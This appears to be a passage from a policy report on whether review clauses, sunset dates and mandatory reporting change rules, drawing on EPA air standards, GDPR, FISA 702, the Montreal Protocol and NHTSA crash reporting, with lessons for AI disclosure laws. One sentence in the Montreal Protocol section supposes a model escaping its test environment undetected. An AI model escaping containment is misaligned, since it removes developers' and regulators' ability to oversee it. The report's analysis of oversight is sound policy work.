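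The Commission sometimes ignores its own findings. In November 2013, its review of vehicle rules warned that emissions tests might not represent real driving, and that cars on the road could exceed the legal limits. Two months later, it published an impact assessment for a new vehicle emissions law that did not take this warning into account. In September 2015, the "Dieselgate" scandal revealed that Volkswagen had programmed cars to cheat in emissions tests. The review had not discovered the cheating, so acting on its warning might not have exposed Volkswagen, but more realistic tests would have made cheating harder.

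In *The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission*, van Voorst and Zwaan examined why the Commission uses some evaluations and not others. From 313 evaluations, they selected three of high technical quality to compare, all managed by the Commission's health department. They then traced the recommendations through later documents and conducted 19 interviews.

| Evaluation | What the Commission did | What happened to the law |
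|---|---|---|
| Seeds and plants, 2008 | Followed almost all eight main recommendations | Parliament rejected the proposal in 2014 |
| Consumer protection, 2012 | Followed five of seven main recommendations | Parliament and the Council adopted a new regulation in 2017 |
| Animal welfare, 2010 | Drafted a proposal but never issued it | No new law followed |

The Commission went ahead with the consumer proposal despite objections from governments, because consumer protection fitted its economic priorities. The researchers had expected it to drop recommendations that Parliament, governments or lobby groups opposed. The Commission's central office stopped the animal welfare draft because the subject did not fit those priorities and a new Commission had promised to propose fewer laws. According to one interview, people at the top of the Commission almost never read such evaluations.

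Three cases from one department cannot establish a general rule. But all three evaluations were good, so poor quality cannot explain why the Commission ignored one of them. The dissertation also found that evaluations had much less influence in fields that were not a priority. AI is a priority for the present Commission, which makes it more likely to act on a review of the AI Act. But the Commission also wants to reduce the burden of EU rules, so it may accept recommendations to loosen the Act more readily than recommendations to tighten it.

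Only the consumer evaluation in this group came from a review clause in the law itself, which required an evaluation after five years. Most of the evaluation's recommendations were included in a formal proposal. The review did lead to a new law, but the proposal came four years after the evaluation, and the law followed a year and a half later.

### Air-quality standards

The air-quality reviews that McCray and colleagues counted as planned adaptation have a much better record of changing rules. In 1977, Congress required a review every five years, with the first reviews due by the end of 1980, and created a seven-member scientific committee. If the EPA proposes a standard that differs significantly from the committee's advice, it must explain why. Anyone can sue the agency for missing a review deadline, and a judge can then set a new one.

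The standards cover six common pollutants. Since 1980 the EPA has reached these decisions on the limits that protect health:

| Pollutant | Reviews that changed the standard | Reviews that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2024 | 2020 |
| Ozone | 1997, 2008, 2015 | 1993, 2020 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 2010 | 1985, 1996, 2018 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 1996, 2019 |
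| Carbon monoxide | None | 1985, 1994, 2011 |

The EPA changed the standard in 11 of 23 decisions, counting its 2024 reconsideration of the 2020 decision. That is a far higher rate than under section 610. But a strict five-year timetable would have produced more than 50 reviews, so the agency did fewer than half of them.

Lawsuits ended some of the longest delays. The EPA set its standard for lead in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years, although scientists kept finding harm to children at lower levels of exposure. In 2004 an environmental group and residents living near a lead smelter in Missouri sued over the missed reviews. A federal court ordered the agency to finish a review, and in October 2008 the EPA cut the limit from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 0.15. The scientific committee had advised a limit no higher than 0.2. The EPA also set its first standard for fine particles,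 in 1997, after a court order in a case brought by the American Lung Association.

The lead case is about as close as this evidence comes to showing cause and effect. Research had accumulated for years without a decision, and the EPA made one when a court deadline required it. The deadline explains the timing, but the tenfold reduction in the limit depended on the research and the officials who assessed it. The EPA could have met the deadline by keeping the old limit, as it did for carbon monoxide in 2011.

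Expert advice has mattered partly because courts can ask why an agency rejected it. In 2006 the EPA kept its yearly limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although most of its scientific advisers wanted a lower one. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had not adequately explained its decision. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in its next review.

The process remains political. In 2011 President Obama asked the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone standard that it was about to issue, and the agency did not tighten the limit until 2015, again under a court deadline. In January 2025 the EPA dismissed every member of its scientific committee, and a government that can replace its experts can influence their advice without having to reject it.

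The EPA began 2026 with problems in its two most active programmes. The five-year deadline for ozone passed in December 2025 without a decision. In November 2025, the agency also asked a federal court to strike down its own 2024 standard for fine particles, which had cut the yearly limit from 12 micrograms to 9. It argued that it had tightened the standard under the previous administration without the full review the law requires. A demanding review procedure can therefore help undo a stricter rule as well as produce one, although it would also slow the adoption of a looser limit.

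### The GDPR reviews

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018, shows how a review can lead to a new law without a court order. Every four years, the European Commission must report on how the regulation is working. The first report was due by 25 May 2020.

The Commission published its first report in June 2020, a month late. It considered the GDPR a success overall and thought it too early for firm conclusions, but it found that differences between national procedures were slowing cases that involve several countries. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads such cases, so Ireland handles many of the complaints about large technology companies.

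The Commission did not propose a regulation until July 2023. Parliament had complained about slow investigations in a March 2021 resolution, and in October 2022 the board of national data protection authorities had sent the Commission a list of procedures that it wanted EU law to harmonise. In its second GDPR report, in July 2024, the Commission urged Parliament and the Council to adopt the regulation, and they did in November 2025. Authorities will normally have 15 months to complete an investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases.

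These rules apply from April 2027, almost seven years after the first report. The Commission found a problem, the people who dealt with it every day suggested solutions, and the legislature acted. No step clearly failed, but the process was still slow, even though the changes concerned procedure and did not alter people's rights or companies' main duties.

The first review probably contributed, because the new law addresses the problem identified in it and the Commission cited the report when it proposed the law. But privacy groups had been complaining about the same delays since the GDPR took effect, and the authorities had their own reasons to want clearer procedures. They might have secured the law even without a review clause. The second review came a year after the proposal, so at most it helped get the law adopted.

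Other proposed changes to the GDPR have less to do with the reviews. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the law. For instance, companies would have to report a data breach only if it is likely to pose a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The 2024 review had called mainly for better enforcement and more guidance. The Commission made the new proposals as part of its campaign to simplify digital rules, which also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

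### Deadlines, experts and the power to act

The regimes differ in three features that could explain their results:

| Review duty | Can outsiders enforce the deadline? | Who checks the evidence? | Can the reviewer change the rule? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 610 | Only in limited cases | Mostly the agency itself | Yes | No change |
| US air-quality standards | Yes, anyone can sue | A committee of outside scientists | Yes | Late reviews, about half of which change the standard |
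| EU evaluations in general | Only governments and EU institutions | Commission staff or consultants | No, but the Commission can propose a law | Late reviews, with uneven use |
| GDPR reviews | Only governments and EU institutions | The Commission, with advice from national authorities | No, but the Commission can propose a law | A procedural law after more than five years |

An enforceable deadline has the clearest effect. When a deadline cannot be enforced, agencies often miss it. R Street Institute's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says* describes a count in which agencies missed 1,400 of the 2,684 dated deadlines that Congress set for federal rules over about 20 years. The institute's own summary, *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015), attributes this to unrealistic dates and the lack of consequences. Often Congress is the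 only party harmed by the delay, and in practice it cannot sue.

The air-quality record shows that the right to sue gives outsiders a way to end an agency's delay, though it does not make the agency meet its deadlines. Lawsuits may also force the agency to put the reviews it was sued over ahead of more urgent ones.

EU deadlines can have legal force too. The Commission had to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones by December 2013. Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act. The Commission adopted criteria for biocides in 2017. Parliament or a government could sue in the same way if the Commission stopped publishing its yearly AI Act reviews. California courts can compel officials to perform a clear legal duty, so a resident could probably ask a court to order an agency to produce an overdue SB 53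 report, though the court could not order the agency to make the report useful.

The evidence that independent experts help is weaker. Outside consultants wrote better EU evaluations, but they may have received larger budgets or easier subjects. The animal welfare evaluation was good but led to nothing. Expert advice seems to have more effect when the agency must answer it publicly, as the EPA must. Neither California's Department of Technology nor New York's new office has to consult a standing committee of independent scientists or explain why it rejected their advice.

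Giving the reviewer power to change the rule removes a step but does not ensure that the rule changes. Agencies that reviewed their rules under section 610 could usually amend them but mostly left them alone. An agency also needs a reason to use its power, such as a lawsuit, a petition or a political priority.

This evidence comes from comparing regimes that also differ in other ways. Air pollution has decades of research behind it, a measurable link to illness, and well-funded groups on both sides willing to go to court. Congress may also have imposed its strongest review duty where it already expected the rules to change. No study in this literature assigned review clauses to some laws and withheld them from similar ones, so nobody can say how many of the 11 revised air standards would have changed without them.

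## Do expiry dates make legislators learn from evidence?

When an agency misses an air-quality review, the old standard stays in force. A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to persuade a majority that it works. They often have the best evidence, since they usually include the agency that runs the programme.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that a significant share of the statutes before Congress end automatically. He favours such laws for newly recognised risks, because legislators can act early and decide again when they know more. His case study is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, so Congress agreed to share their losses for three years and ordered the Treasury to assess the programme before it ended. The Treasury reported in June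 2005 that the programme had steadied the market but would probably hold back private insurance if it continued unchanged. That December, Congress renewed the programme and made insurers bear more of the losses, which it might not have done without the expiry date.

Ranchordás (2015) makes a similar case for new technologies. When regulators cannot predict what a product will do, she suggests temporary rules that they test and review systematically. She also suggests that they sometimes wait for more information or use a "sunrise clause", which sets out requirements now but applies them later. Her wider work covers experimental laws, which apply a rule to some people or places for a limited time so that officials can compare the results. Frontier AI has too few large developers for a good comparison group, but a state could still require reports of near misses for two years and see whether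 anyone found the reports useful.

Others doubt that legislators learn much. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunsets do not usually give lawmakers better information. A law may expire before anyone can measure its effects, as Utah's nearly did. Legislators may also renew it out of habit, or let it lapse because they run out of time. Each renewal gives lobbyists another chance to ask for favours, and the companies that can afford to lobby every few years are seldom the ones legislators could learn most from. There is little research to settle the dispute. Bar-Siman-Tov, who carried out one of the few empirical studies of temporary laws, describes a "dearth" of evidence about how legislatures use them.

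### State sunset laws since 1976

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, which scheduled agencies, and not just individual rules, for termination. By 1982, 36 states had some version of a sunset law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) reported that a third of the states with sunset laws had already extended them to more agencies.

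South Dakota suspended its sunset law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, and the Mercatus Center counts five states that had repealed theirs by 2014. Other states substantially rewrote their laws. A common complaint was that the reviews took a lot of time and money and led to few closures. Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* likewise notes that states have terminated few agencies this way.

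Closures are a poor measure of learning, though, since a good review may show that an agency should continue with changes. In Texas, which has the best-known record, most agencies expire on a set date, usually every 12 years, unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue them. Before that date, staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission study the agency. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds hearings and recommends changes.

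The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7% of the reviews, and abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work. The commission estimates the savings and extra revenue at $1.1 billion, although it is judging its own value. It also reports that 80% of its recommendations have been adopted. It may avoid recommending things that legislators would reject, but the procedure probably helps too. The Legislature must pass a bill to keep an agency going, so the recommendations can become law through that bill, and some legislators have already worked through the evidence. California's Department of Technology will have neither advantage when it submits its advice on definitions.

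People can also use a bill that must pass to pursue unrelated goals. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups use sunset bills to expand government. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up a bill to keep several agencies going, including the one that licenses doctors, to force a special session on property taxes and on which public toilets transgender people could use. The agencies' futures were still unresolved when Mulverhill (2017) described the commission's work that July in *The Texas Sunset Review Process*. Legislators saved the agencies in the special session, but the dispute had nothing to do with their performance.

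The Mercatus Center concludes that state legislatures use sunset review mainly to bargain with agencies. Many legislators work part-time and know much less than the officials they oversee, but officials listen to them if the threat of abolition is believable. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study in which state sunset laws were associated with the most consistent economic gains when they applied to agencies. He argues that sunset laws work best when legislators must actively choose renewal, and that otherwise the expiry dates become symbolic. The study found only a correlation, and economic gains do not show that legislators learned from evidence.

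### Drug-review fees and surveillance

Congress also attaches expiry dates to particular federal laws. Four of them have had very different fates:

| Law | Who loses directly if it expires | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-review fees | The regulator, drug companies and patients | Renewed in 2022, until September 2027 |
| Section 702 surveillance | Intelligence agencies | Expired in June 2026, but collection continues under a court order |
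| Chemical-plant security | The regulator and, to some extent, the plants | Expired in July 2023 |
| Cyber information sharing | Companies that share information | Expired in September 2025, now extended to 11 December 2026 |

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees that help fund its reviews of new medicines. In return, the FDA commits to targets, such as deciding on 90% of standard applications within a set number of months. Congress renews the fees every five years. Well before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate new targets with the industry, consult patient groups and publish minutes of the talks. They send Congress the resulting proposals in the January before the fees expire.

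Congress has clearly used some renewals to respond to evidence. In 2004 the manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and Congress used the 2007 renewal to let the FDA order safety studies of drugs already on sale. The 2012 package changed how the FDA reviews the newest types of drug and provided for an independent evaluation of that change, so negotiators had findings to discuss before the next deadline. However, because the industry takes part in the talks, many of the targets concern speed, which companies care about most, and people with other concerns have less influence over what the FDA measures.

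Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. These include their messages with Americans, which the FBI can search. Congress has set a new expiry date at every renewal since 2008 and has generally amended the section at the same time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

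The 2024 renewal of FISA Section 702 shows legislators using evidence. Critics had traced improper FBI searches partly to weak supervision, and Congress required by law that a supervisor or lawyer approve most searches for Americans' messages. The number of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The renewal does not explain the whole decline, because the FBI had already tightened its own procedures before the act. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that Congress made 56 changes in 2024, yet supporters and critics still disagreed about what the figures showed. Lawfare notes that supporters of the programme also had to accept a short renewal, with the section expiring again in two years.

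In April 2026 the Senate rejected a three-year renewal of FISA Section 702 to which the House had attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, as Fox News' *Trump signs stopgap FISA extension after Senate blocks long-term renewal* recounts. Congress settled for a 45-day extension, the latest renewal to date. In exchange, Senator Ron Wyden secured a deal to declassify a secret court opinion on the programme within 15 days, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Defenders of sunsets hope that sceptics will use deadlines to obtain evidence in this way. But the section expired on 12 June, and by 22 June the government did not appear to have published the opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

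The immediate reasons for the lapse had little to do with surveillance. Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte was due to become acting intelligence chief, and President Trump demanded that Congress pass an election bill as well, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). It was Section 702's first lapse since 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted.

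Collection continued because the law lets existing court orders run until they expire, in this case in March 2027. That protects the agencies if the section lapses by accident, but it also makes the deadline less urgent. In November, supporters were trying to restore the section through the yearly defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, argues that they wanted to act before a new Democratic majority could reform the section.

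### Two laws that lapsed despite industry support

The federal chemical security programme, which began in 2007, required plants with dangerous chemicals to report them and, if officials considered the risk high, to follow a security plan. In 2013 GAO estimated that officials might need another seven to nine years to review the backlog of plans. The programme's renewal in 2014 led to improvements, including a faster procedure for plants with lower risks.

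In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme again, with support from the chemical industry. The Senate could pass the bill quickly only if no senator objected, and Rand Paul objected. The Senate left for its summer break and the programme expired. Two years later Congress had still not restored it.

The lapse also cut off information. Inspectors had been visiting about 160 plants a month, and more than a third of inspections found at least one gap in security. Once the programme ended, plants no longer had to report newly acquired chemicals, and officials could no longer require inspections. Anyone who wants to revive the programme now has to argue largely from old data, without current inspection results to test claims that nothing has gone wrong since 2023.

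The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack with one another or the government. It expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in stopgap spending laws, but it has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

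*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Paul, who now chairs the relevant Senate committee, is again the main obstacle. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). That demand does not depend on whether companies share useful information about attacks.

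Michael Daniel, who leads an industry group for sharing threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also wants the law to cover new AI threats more clearly. The stopgaps only extend the 2015 text, so Congress has repeatedly voted on the law without making the update its users have asked for.

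### Why some laws survive their deadlines

Whether Congress renews a law seems to depend more on how soon and how much a lapse would hurt than on whether the regulated companies stand to lose. Chemical companies, banks and utilities asked for renewal too, but with less success than drug companies. Without the drug fees, the FDA would soon have to lay off reviewers, and companies and patients would wait longer for new drugs. A chemical plant can operate normally without a federal inspection, and most companies can keep sharing cyber information for a while, though with more legal risk.

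The drug fees also reach Congress as a negotiated package, months before the deadline. That leaves fewer disputes for the final weeks, though Congress still left the 2022 renewal until the last day. Broad agreement was not enough in the two cases that Paul blocked, because one senator could use up time that the Senate lacked or was unwilling to spend. The four cases differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. But where renewal improved a law, someone had usually found a specific problem before the deadline, such as the FBI's weak supervision or the backlog of chemical security plans.

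### An expiry date in a disclosure law

An AI disclosure law would be closer to the chemical programme than to the drug fees. If the law expired, developers would have less paperwork and could keep selling their models. The public would lose information, but few people would notice the missing reports. Some developers might defend the law because it also binds their rivals or because they fear something stricter, but these reasons are weaker than the drug industry's need for prompt reviews.

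Expiry would also cut off the evidence needed to decide whether to bring the law back. A sunset therefore has a bigger downside in a disclosure law than in a subsidy or tax break, whose effects officials can usually study from other records. There is still a case for a sunset, because agencies can go on producing reports that nobody reads, and an expiry date would at least make legislators ask whether the burden was worthwhile.

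If legislators want the pressure of an expiry date, they need to leave enough time for evidence. Suppose a law lasts five years, reviewers need one year to study the reports, and legislators need another to act on the findings. The review can cover only the first three years. A two-year law on the same schedule would leave no time to collect evidence.

In Colorado, state reviewers assess a regulatory programme before its termination date, and if legislators do nothing, the programme gets a one-year wind-up, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*. A disclosure law could usefully copy this by keeping reporting duties in force during that year. Judging by Section 702, the extra time may also encourage legislators to delay, but for a disclosure law that risk is probably smaller than the risk of losing the reports by accident.

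Legislators could also put the expiry date on something developers want to keep. California and New York can already let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. If that permission expired every three years unless the state renewed it, developers would have a reason to show that the federal reports were good enough. If they failed to show this, or if the state missed the renewal date, they would go back to reporting under state law.

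## Which regimes have turned reported data into new rules?

An expiry date can force a decision, but officials still need evidence and a reason to act on it. Five well-known regimes have collected evidence about a risk for years, with very different results. Governments used the evidence to tighten the ozone treaty many times, while American scientists and officials used it to loosen the rules on genetic engineering. The first national totals for toxic pollution probably helped produce a stricter law. Regulators overlooked a deadly fault despite carmakers' early-warning reports, and reports on automated driving have so far led to more changes in the reporting requirement than in the rules for cars.

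### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its original limits were modest. Industrialised countries had to freeze their consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, at 1986 levels and halve it by mid-1998. They only had to freeze their consumption of halons, which are used in some fire extinguishers.

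The negotiators expected to revise these limits. Each country must report every year how much of each controlled chemical it produces, imports and exports. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the limits at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. The panels study the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes. Governments therefore learn at the same time how serious the harm is and how fast they could reduce it.

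Governments can change the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them. Covering a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

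The London meeting of June 1990 adopted both adjustments and an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) noted that "only the amendment needs to be approved". The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took more than two years.

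These were the main changes for industrialised countries:

| Meeting | Adjustments to existing limits | New chemicals added by amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs: 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, phase-out from 2000. Halons: 50% cut from 1995, phase-out from 2000 | Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and more CFCs |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs: 75% cut from 1994, phase-out from 1996. Halons: phase-out from 1994 | HCFCs (a milder substitute for CFCs) and methyl bromide (a pesticide) |
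| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide: 25% cut from 2001, 50% from 2005, phase-out from 2010 | None |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide: 25% cut from 1999, 50% from 2001, 70% from 2003, phase-out from 2005 | None |
| Beijing, 1999 | CFCs made for developing countries: phase-out from 2010 | Bromochloromethane |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs: cut from 2010 raised from 65% to 75% | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | HFCs (greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs and HCFCs) |

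Developing countries received later deadlines and, from 1990, money to help them comply. Most of the phase-outs allow exemptions for uses that have no good substitute. In 2018 the parties also loosened a limit slightly, letting countries keep using small amounts of HCFCs for a few extra purposes, such as maintaining old fire-protection equipment.

The assessments influenced the early changes. According to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990), the parties acted "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6". Between 1987 and 1990, scientists established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and they measured ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. The cost of acting was also falling. The chemical company DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and substitutes soon became available for most uses. The parties might have moved more slowly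 if the panels had reported the same damage but no affordable way to prevent it.

Most of the decisive evidence came from atmospheric measurements rather than countries' own reports. The measurements also provide an independent check on those reports. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production of it. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. AI regulators have no comparable check, so outsiders may never know if a model escapes its test environment but stays inside the company's network.

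### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, less than two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every year, American manufacturers must report how much of each listed chemical their plants release, and the EPA publishes the figures. Like SB 53, the inventory requires companies to disclose a risk but not to limit it.

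The first national totals appeared on 12 April 1989. EPA (1989) reported that plants had released 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987. In almost 20 years, the agency had set standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act required standards to provide an "ample margin of safety", and officials feared this would mean closing factories that emitted chemicals with no known safe dose. Environmental groups compared the new totals with the agency's record and called the federal programme a failure.

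President George H. W. Bush proposed a clean-air bill in mid-1989 and signed the final version in November 1990, 19 months after the EPA published the totals. The law listed 189 hazardous air pollutants, and the EPA no longer had to establish a safe level for each one before acting. The EPA had to make large plants match the emission levels that the best performers in their industry already achieved, and later check whether the remaining risk required stricter limits. A plant counted as large if it could emit 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several.

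Congress would probably have passed a clean-air law without the inventory's data, because much of the pressure for one came from elsewhere. Members of Congress had been proposing bills on toxic air pollution since the mid-1980s. Bush had promised cleaner air in his 1988 campaign, and the new Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, had long wanted a stronger law. Acid rain and city smog, which the inventory did not cover, were central to the debate.

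The inventory is more likely to have strengthened the part of the law on toxic chemicals. It gave supporters a striking national figure, and members of Congress could look up the plants in their own districts. Companies could not easily dispute numbers they had supplied. But the inventory recorded emissions by weight, which indicates little about how toxic a chemical is or how many people breathe it. Supporters could use it to show that the old approach had left large emissions uncontrolled, but not to work out which limits to set. The EPA's long difficulty in regulating one chemical at a time did more to shape the new approach.

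The first totals also included a misleading figure of 9.7 billion pounds going into rivers, lakes and other waters in 1987. EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990) gave only 0.36 billion for the following year. Most of this 96% drop occurred because the EPA had removed sodium sulphate, a salt of low toxicity, from the list. The air total fell much less, from 2.7 billion to 2.43 billion pounds, so this figure, which mattered most in the debate on air pollution, was more reliable.

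The inventory had some effects without a new law. The economist James Hamilton, who later wrote a history of it called *Regulation through Revelation*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the EPA released the first data. The agency also used the inventory to choose targets for a voluntary programme, which aimed to cut releases and transfers of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995 (Grayson 1992, *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*). Companies reached the 50% target a year early, although some of the reduction had happened before the programme began.

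Congress and the EPA also revised the reporting duty. EPA (2015) records that a separate law in November 1990 added information on recycling and treatment, and that a year later the agency was considering adding more chemicals, more industries and data on how companies used chemicals. It added the chemicals and industries during the 1990s but never the data on use. In 2006 it let more plants file a shorter form to reduce paperwork, and in 2009 Congress reversed that change. Researchers, state officials and people living near the plants had come to use the public data, and they noticed when some of it disappeared.

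### Genetic engineering rules that loosened

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered bacterium could spread disease. Biologists voluntarily paused some experiments in 1974. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Talbot, an NIH official, explains that each type of experiment had to meet a level of "physical containment" (laboratory precautions) and of "biological containment" (the use of organisms unlikely to survive outside). The guidelines banned a few experiments.

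NIH then loosened the rules in steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for many experiments, exemptions for others, and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of bacteria |
| 1981 | Exemptions for most experiments with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, with case-by-case review in place of the remaining bans |

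The 1980 change mattered most for everyday research, because about 80% of studies used K-12, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). A committee of outside advisers discussed each proposed change and the public's comments in an open meeting, and the NIH director made the final decision. The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, which made them enforceable and let the director change them without new legislation. The Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) mentions a researcher who lost NIH funding after carrying out the first gene-transfer experiments on people, in 1980.

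The lack of reported accidents supported looser rules, but it was weak evidence on its own because a laboratory might not notice or report an infection. NIH also had studies designed to test the danger, which found that K-12 survived poorly in the human gut and was hard to turn into a dangerous germ. In one series of experiments, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Nobody had decided in advance which results would justify relaxing the guidelines, so the committee had to judge each result as it arrived.

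Many of the people judging the evidence had an interest in the outcome, because strict containment slowed biologists' own research. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, insisted on a broader committee before approving the 1978 revision. The government added 14 members that December, six of them non-biologists. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the revision was hard to complete.

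The committee later reviewed experiments that used altered genes to treat patients. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed to abolish the committee and give up NIH's power to approve experiments. NIH eventually kept a smaller committee without that power. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene-therapy trial. NIH then found that researchers using the same type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events, and it clarified and strengthened the reporting rules. NIH had therefore reduced its oversight of these trials without much of the evidence about their safety.

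### Carmakers' early-warning reports

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after crashes involving Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. Regulators eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Under the act, large carmakers send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quarterly reports on matters such as injury claims, warranty repairs and customer complaints. An unusual number of claims about one part should alert the agency to a defect. NHTSA can then investigate and, if necessary, order a recall without writing a new rule.

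The agency nevertheless missed one of the worst defects of the period. A faulty ignition switch in some General Motors (GM) cars could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. NHTSA had information about the switch as early as 2007, including a state trooper's report on a fatal crash, but GM did not begin the recall until 2014. The defect caused at least 124 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*.

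The Transportation Department's inspector general examined the failure in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). NHTSA staff had noticed that airbags were failing to open in GM cars, but the inspector general found that they decided not to investigate. The audit identified weaknesses at several points in the feedback loop:

- **Reporting.** Carmakers sorted problems into 24 broad categories, and the National Law Review notes that they often classified similar faults differently. The ignition fault, for instance, could plausibly go under the electrical system or the airbags. Some reports were missing altogether. Honda admitted in 2014 that it had left out more than 1,700 claims of death or injury over 11 years.
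- **Analysis.** NHTSA had four analysts for the early-warning data, according to Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*. The Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* lists poor training and a lack of statistically valid analysis among the audit's findings.
- **Decision.** The defects office favoured problems that were most likely to end in a recall, as the DOT Office of Inspector General told the Senate.

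A small office that favours likely recalls to make good use of its time gives less attention to defects that nobody yet understands, because staff cannot predict a recall until they know the cause. An early-warning system should be most useful for those defects.

NHTSA agreed to carry out all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations. In December 2015, Congress authorised extra money for vehicle safety on the condition that NHTSA complete them. This gave the agency a strong reason to improve, but it also withheld money from an office whose problems came partly from a lack of staff. A further audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a training plan in response to recommendations from 2011 but had not carried it out.

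### The crash order for automated driving

The early-warning reports were also a poor source of evidence about automated driving. They did not identify cars with automated systems, they arrived only quarterly, and carmakers had to report a death only if somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives these as reasons for creating a separate reporting duty.

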